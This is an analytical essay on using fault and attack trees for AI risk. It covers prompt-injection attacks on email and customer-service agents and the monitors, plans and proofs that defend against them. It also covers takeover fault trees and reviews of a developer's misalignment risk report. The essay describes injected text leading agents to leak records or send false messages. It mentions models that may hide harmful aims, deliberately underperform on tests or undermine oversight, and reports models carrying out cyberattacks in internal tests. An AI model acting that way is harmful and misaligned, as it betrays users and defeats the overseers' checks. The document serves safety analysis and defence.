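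Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. In the second design, the model first writes a two-step plan to read the calendar and email the boss. An instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a step or a recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

The plan may also leave some details open. If the user asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant has to use the mailbox to work out who they are, and an outsider's email could influence which people it chooses.

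CaMeL, a system published in 2025, develops the fifth design further. It works like this:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text when the program needs something from it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with information such as where it came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as "private notes may not go to outsiders".

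*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this works without access to the model's internals. But CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and features of that language make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

The tags can also block legitimate work. In Dongol's simplified version, the policy blocks every outgoing message that contains a private value. This is safe whatever the second model does, but it blocks the honest reply the user wanted. The tags also miss some leaks. If the program sends a 1 or a 0 depending on something private, neither message is private, but the choice between them reveals one bit of private information. CaMeL has a stricter mode that is meant to prevent this.

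Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that planning in advance would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about agents in general, because many real tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. For example, an assistant cannot plan for "do what the landlord's email asks" until it has read the email. Most tests leave out such tasks, so a defence that ignores everything the agent reads can look better than it is.

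Wang and colleagues therefore built a test with five kinds of context-dependent task and tried eight defences on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Defences that control the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some used up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent. Others refused so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks.

Asking the user for approval keeps more of the agent's usefulness, but the protection depends on what the user approves. Dongol shows that when a user permits one message, intending a particular reply, an injected instruction can use up that permission to send private data, and the system then blocks the real reply. If the user approves the exact text and recipient, only that message can go out. Someone who can see when messages arrive may still learn a little, because an injected copy of the approved reply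 arrives earlier than the real one would have.

### Moving the burden to ordinary code

In most of these designs, ordinary software, which Dongol calls a monitor, decides what the model may do. The monitor allows or refuses each tool call and each attempt to read untrusted content. If it works, the model can obey an attacker without causing harm, so the requirements apply mainly to the monitor.

Dongol proved a theorem about a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same task and monitor but never obeys injected instructions. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use, the agent can leak only what the copy could leak. This holds for any task that the agent plans before reading the text. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers only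 one tool call, that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages.

A monitor that refuses everything also passes this test, because the imaginary copy is equally useless. So developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

The theorem also depends on seven assumptions about the software around the model. In an attack tree, a failure of any of them would be a way around the monitor. For the email assistant, they lead to requirements such as these:

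- The model can use tools and read untrusted text only through the monitor.
- The monitor withdraws the tools before the untrusted text reaches the model.
- Showing an answer to the user never loads an image from an outside address.
- A new session keeps nothing that the model read in an earlier one.
- Outsiders cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations does not qualify.

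A programmer can work from this list, but not from a requirement like "the model never obeys an outsider". The listed requirements are also precise enough for formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can cover every input of a given kind, including those that nobody has tested.

Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects language models to greatly reduce that work, so that engineers can verify far more software. For the email assistant, a proof might show that the program never sends a message to an address outside the list of permitted recipients.

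Kleppmann explains that we can rely on a language model's proofs without trusting the model, because a small program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. Dongol used the language model Claude to help write his theorems and proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines, and the proof checker Isabelle verified all of them.

The checker cannot verify that the specification is right. A program that sends mail only to permitted recipients is still unsafe if the attacker's address is on the list. Dongol's theorem applies to a mathematical model of an agent, so a developer also has to show that the real software satisfies the seven assumptions.

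### Testing a published tree

Van hamme and colleagues drew attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their example, the developer of a booking website uses it to answer customers' emails and query the customer database, and gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In one of the trees, a malicious customer tries to get other customers' records. Simplified, it looks like this:

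- Other customers' records leave the system (AND)
  - The customer manipulates the model
  - The model sends the records out (OR)
    - Through a command that contacts an outside computer
    - By email
    - Through an image or link in a message to the developer

Each leaf gets a likelihood rating of low, moderate or high. An OR gate takes the highest rating among its branches, and an AND gate takes the lowest. The risk rating combines the resulting likelihood with the severity of the harm, which is high here. The likelihood of manipulation stays high whatever the developer does, because the agent has to read customers' mail. The AND gate therefore takes the other branch's rating, just as if the analyst had set manipulation to true.

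| Protection | Manipulation | Sending the records out | Risk (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox with no network | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious web addresses from messages | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox does not change the risk because the email tool and Telegram run outside it. Without the tree, a developer might have assumed that the sandbox was enough.

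The reduction to 3 is less convincing. The attacker is a customer, and the agent can't answer customers' mail, which is part of its job, unless they are on the list of permitted recipients. If this customer is on the list, the agent can put other people's records in its reply. A rating of "low" therefore seems too optimistic unless the developer checks each reply.

The tree has no separate condition for D, the agent's ability to read the records. Comparing the tree with {U, D, X} therefore suggests a better requirement, that the database give the agent only the records of the customer it is answering. The agent would then have no other customer's records to send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for a customer-service chatbot.

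*MATRA* covers accidents as well as attacks, as the cancelled bookings show, but its table of possible harms marks an accidental leak from the customer database as not applicable. Yet an agent that answers many customers could easily include one customer's booking in a reply to another. The same restriction on D would prevent this.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack-defence trees for a medical system, with a leak of patient records as one of the goals. In a small tree that illustrates the method, the attacker gains access to the model's input, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages, and then carries out a prompt injection. In the tree, these steps are enough to reach the goal. If the analyst assumes that the injection works, the only requirement left is to protect the input. If the tree also included conditions for which records the model can read and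 where it can send them, the hospital could also prevent the leak by restricting either one.

### Harm through permitted actions

Limiting the agent to one customer's records protects the other customers, but the agent can still promise that customer a refund the company does not offer. This requires no unusual tool use, only a reply to someone the agent is supposed to answer.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on its purpose and whose instruction led to it. A monitor that checks only the tool and the recipient cannot distinguish these cases. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that passwords and other credentials can give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

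Dongol's proofs do not cover this problem. They concern leaks, not attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, and even some unwanted disclosures pass his test. For example, if an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an outsider can obtain it through an injected instruction and the disclosure will still pass, because the outsider could have learned the same information by asking for a meeting.

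Suppose the top event is "a colleague acts on a false message from the assistant". If we assume the model obeys instructions in untrusted text, the cut set is the presence of that text, the ability to write to colleagues, and a colleague who believes the message. The assistant's job includes reading untrusted text and writing to colleagues. Planning the assistant's actions in advance helps only partly, because an outsider's text can still change the wording of a planned email.

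The user could check every message, which would add the user's error to the cut set, but this check is not very reliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in a message. The user's error and the model's may also have a common cause, such as an email that convincingly imitates a supplier.

The remaining option is to change what happens after the message arrives. If the assistant tells the accounts department that a supplier has a new bank account, the department can call the supplier on a number it already had. It can also limit what it pays into a new account until the supplier confirms the first payment. Neither requirement depends on anyone deciding whether the message was genuine.

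## Can the catastrophic risks of frontier AI be put in a fault tree?

Nobody has seen an AI system take control from humanity, whereas trapped railway passengers and leaked company mailboxes are familiar failures. An analyst who draws a tree for an AI takeover has no failure records and no finished design to work from, so the result depends heavily on which conditions the analyst includes and which gates the analyst uses to join them.

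### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree. A superintelligence is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They consider only one way of reaching it, in which people build a "seed AI" that then repeatedly improves itself. The top of their tree, in simpler words, is:

- A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe (AND)
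  - It becomes powerful enough to dominate the world (AND)
    - Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence
    - Someone builds a seed AI
    - Containment fails
  - It uses that power unsafely (AND)
    - People try to make its goals safe and fail, or do not try
    - The AI does not make its own goals safe
    - Nothing deters it

All six conditions must hold, so removing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Of these, engineers can only address the seed AI, containment and the attempts to make the AI's goals safe. If self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, no requirement will change that. Some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative by itself, and others think it would be impossible to deter, but a developer cannot use either view to decide what to build.

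Each of these has branches of its own. A seed AI could have a new design or copy a human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into data and simulating the brain. Barrett and Baum also add an "other" leaf in several places, for routes that nobody has thought of.

The gate under "containment fails" is harder to interpret. The paper first states that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and then restates this with "and". By the rule about necessary causes, the gate is an AND. Both have to fail, because if the limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain. An OR gate would imply that a developer who had reliably stopped self-improvement still needed to contain a superintelligence that did not exist.

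The tree's structure also depends on the choice of top event. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Counting the loss of control as a catastrophe would remove the second half of the tree, and with it three of the six ways to prevent the top event.

They give no probabilities, but they hoped that others would add numbers later. They wanted the tree to help people discuss the risk, find the main uncertainties, choose early signs to watch for and see where an intervention would act. For example, they connect research review boards to each type of seed AI project, but connect enhancing human abilities only to slow self-improvement, because people could not keep up with fast self-improvement.

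### Gates that nobody is sure of

Two gates in the tree are labelled "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum do not know whether one of the measures that might give an AI safe goals is enough or whether all are necessary. Developers can build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to further training, and anything else. They can also take measures while it is improving itself.

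The table shows how much this matters. For illustration, it assumes that each of the five fails half the time, independently of the others.

| Gate between built-in and later measures | Gate among the four built-in measures | What safe goals require | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | Any one of the five | 3% |
| AND | OR | All four built-in measures, or the later ones | 47% |
| OR | AND | Any built-in measure, and the later ones | 53% |
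| OR | OR | All five | 97% |

Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates. If all combinations are equally likely, the average chance of failure is 50%, but this average doesn't help decide what to build. Requiring all five measures would work whichever gates are right, but it is also the most expensive option. Research that established which gates are right could save most of that cost.

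### Six conditions, multiplied

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a list of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His six conditions cover the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% |
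| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but are still attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

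The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that lists like this tend to understate the risk. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get 2%.

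In a fault tree, Carlsmith's list is an AND gate with six inputs, and each objection describes a possible problem with the gate or the parts of the tree around it.

**The conditions may not be necessary.** An unnecessary condition makes the catastrophe look less likely than it is. To test a condition, the analyst supposes that it is false and asks whether the catastrophe could still happen. Carlsmith's third condition fails this test. Even if safe systems were nearly as easy to build as unsafe ones, one careless developer might deploy an unsafe one. If the chance of catastrophe in that case were 5%, it would add 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05, or about 1.6 percentage points, to Carlsmith's total of 5%.

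That changes the number only modestly, but it has a worse effect on the requirements. If the third condition were necessary, making safe systems easy to build would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Because the condition is not necessary, someone also has to stop careless developers.

**The conditions may be correlated.** If they are, the AND gate needs conditional probabilities, as it does for two detectors that tend to fail on the same pictures. Suppose there are three conditions, and controlling AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, and if it is easy, 10%. Each condition has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying the three overall chances gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three hold is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

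Carlsmith's arithmetic is sound because his probabilities are conditional, but people may not be able to estimate such probabilities accurately. In the example, the correct figures are 50% for the first condition, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two. A forecaster who began at 50% may be reluctant to write down 89%. The correlation could also be negative, since a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth condition less likely.

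**The list may omit other routes.** The AND gate can be correct, but it belongs under an OR gate with other inputs. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the kind of catastrophe he describes, so it is the probability of one cut set and not of every catastrophe AI could cause. Barrett and Baum's tree has the same limit, because it leaves out any AI that does damage without first improving itself. Their "other" leaves are all too far down the tree to cover this case.

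Soares has also argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If three things must all go right and each independently has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 51%. An analyst can draw this as an OR gate over the three failures. But if survival doesn't really require all three, the OR gate overstates the danger, just as the AND gate understated it.

So counting ANDs and ORs does not settle the argument. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include Soares and Yudkowsky, rests its case on four claims: AI will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, those goals are very likely to be wrong, and building a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. These claims also form an AND gate. If each had a 95% chance of being true, the product would be 81%. The two sides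 disagree mostly about how likely each step is, which a tree can show but not resolve.

### One sentence, several trees

A wrong gate can also come from careless notation. Touzet and colleagues illustrate fault trees with an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Their example has four conditions:

- F: AI generates highly convincing fakes
- U: human overseers fail to detect them
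- T: AI delivers them to persuadable voters
- R: a platform's recommendations amplify them

They join the four conditions as "F AND U OR T OR R", without brackets. By the usual convention, AND is applied before OR, which gives "(F AND U) OR T OR R", so T or R alone would be enough. A reader could equally take F as necessary and the other three as alternatives, which gives "F AND (U OR T OR R)". The table compares these two readings with a third tree that does not fit the sentence. It gives each condition an invented 10% chance and treats the conditions as independent.

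| Tree | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets | Chance of the top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| (F and U) or T or R | {F, U}, {T}, {R} | {F, T, R}, {U, T, R} | 19.8% |
| F and (U or T or R) | {F, U}, {F, T}, {F, R} | {F}, {U, T, R} | 2.7% |
| F and U and (T or R) | {F, U, T}, {F, U, R} | {F}, {U}, {T, R} | 0.2% |

Under the first reading, even perfect detection of fakes would not be enough without rules for targeting and recommendations. Under the second, a law or technical measure that prevented convincing fakes would be enough by itself.

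Both readings fail the test of sufficiency. In the first, targeting destabilises an election even when there is nothing to deliver. In the second, undetected fakes destabilise it even if no voter sees them. The third tree makes more sense because it requires the fakes to be convincing, escape detection and reach voters by one route or the other. It also changes the requirement, since reliable detection would now prevent the top event. This tree is still doubtful, because crude fakes might work on some voters and detected fakes might be corrected too late.

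Touzet and colleagues present this four-leaf example only as an illustration in a table of methods, not as a finished analysis. But for a real tree with hundreds of leaves, a regulator would need to see the gates drawn, or at least the brackets.

### Adding numbers

Some researchers are adapting the methods of nuclear engineers to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a fault tree of components is not enough. A power grid consists of generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail while it is running, which they compare to a control system that could rewrite its own logic.

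The framework therefore begins with the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from these to possible harms, and backward from the harms. They place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of giving an exact probability, and write down their assumptions.

The framework estimates likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if they do. This is an AND gate with conditional probabilities, so it avoids the arithmetic mistake in the second objection. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the uncertainty compounds when they are multiplied. If each chance is uncertain by a factor of ten, the result can be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

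Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for more precise estimates. Like Touzet and colleagues, they work at the non-profit SaferAI, and they object that frontier companies set thresholds for what a model can do when the thing to limit is the harm that results. They have developed their method mainly on cyberattacks. It works like this:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists give 560 combinations, most of which they discard as implausible or unrepresentative.
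2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of succeeding at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose tests of AI models that are relevant to each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
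6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, to get a range for the total damage.

In an invented example, 20 groups without AI each attempt five attacks a year. An attack must succeed at three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attacks succeed. Each success causes $10 million in damage, so the expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $50 million a year. With AI, 30 groups each attempt eight attacks a year, the chances rise to 60%, 50% and 40%, so 12% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $12 million in damage. The expected damage rises to about $346 million a year, nearly seven times as much, though no single input rose by more than 60%.

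Several of their rules for building scenarios address the objections to Carlsmith's list. They leave out steps that an attack could succeed without, which deals with unnecessary conditions. They avoid steps whose outcome would change the attack's path, although this does not make the remaining steps independent. They also stop splitting a step when naming its parts would leave out too many other ways to achieve it. For example, an expert who estimates the probability that "the attacker gets into the network" can allow for routes nobody has listed.

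The weak point is the reliance on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has many past attacks to learn from. There are no past cases of an AI system escaping human control, and step 3 has no clear meaning for that scenario because it can't happen without AI.

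### What Europe asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes this a practical problem for developers. It asks those with the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks and to model how those risks could arise (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts do not agree on what they are, so a developer could submit a fault tree, a set of scenarios or something else.

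Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, doubt that the older methods can work for frontier AI without major changes. They argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant fails, but not the ways a general-purpose AI system fails in an open-ended environment. They see more promise in combining several approaches, including Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of each event can depend on the events before it.

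They are right about the failure modes, and a Bayesian network has the same problem, since somebody has to name its events. But a tree doesn't always need the failure modes. The tree for the email assistant gave useful requirements without them, and the *Reactor Safety Study*'s reviewers asked only for assurance that any missing failures added little to the risk.

Developers of frontier AI lack this assurance. Engineers could put an amplifier's 28 rare failures into one leaf because they had records for that type of amplifier. A developer has no such records for a model more capable than any before it, and that model may have access to far more than a mailbox.

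### When one condition carries the argument

An AI system that looks for ways around its safeguards is more like an attacker than a worn component. As in an attack tree, a safeguard holds as long as every attack on it needs more skill than the system has.

Much of the current case for the safety of frontier models takes this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the company that develops Claude, assesses the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, causes a catastrophe. It makes eight claims, among them that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that the company would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment, and that it has considered the important routes to harm. Reduced to its main conditions, the tree is:

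- A misaligned model causes a catastrophe (AND)
  - G: the model has a seriously harmful aim
  - K: the model is capable of carrying it out
  - S: the safeguards fail to stop it

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's own report. In the tree, there was good evidence for only one of the three path sets, {K}.

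If, to use invented numbers, G has a chance of 10%, K of 1% and S of 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000. Once the model is capable enough, K rises to 100% and the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 20. To get back to 1 in 2,000, the developer would have to reduce G to 1% and S to 5%, for example, and have evidence for both figures.

Even this assumes that the evidence for G and S is unaffected, which is unlikely. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Several of the other claims depend on it, because finding no sign of a harmful aim is much less reassuring if the model could hide one. Losing one condition would weaken the case for the others, much as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two detectors.

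A developer's own work is also meant to remove K. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capabilities in support of a low-risk verdict. On the separate risk of AI automating research, METR (2026) agreed in May that the danger from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because the model was not capable enough. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models as low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

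The evidence on G has also become less reassuring. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

When K lapses, two path sets remain. To rely on {G}, a developer would have to show that the model has no seriously harmful aim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that models may simply have learned to do well on the tests. That leaves {S}, safeguards that hold even if the model is both capable and hostile. The requirements might be:

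- Before using a more capable model, the developer tests whether it has the abilities that the safety argument assumes it lacks.
- The tests allow for a model that deliberately does badly.
- A low-risk verdict expires as soon as a model has those abilities.
- From then on, the developer uses the model only behind safeguards that have withstood determined attempts to defeat them, by people or models at least as skilled.
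- If no safeguards meet that standard, the developer does not use the model or train a more capable one.

The last item restores K by holding capabilities down, which is the only path set that the evidence in METR's review supported.

The first item also needs a test schedule, as the pressure sensor on the train doors does. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, reports in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that METR found the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. If testing every six months was once often enough to catch a new ability in time, keeping the same margin now requires testing every three months.
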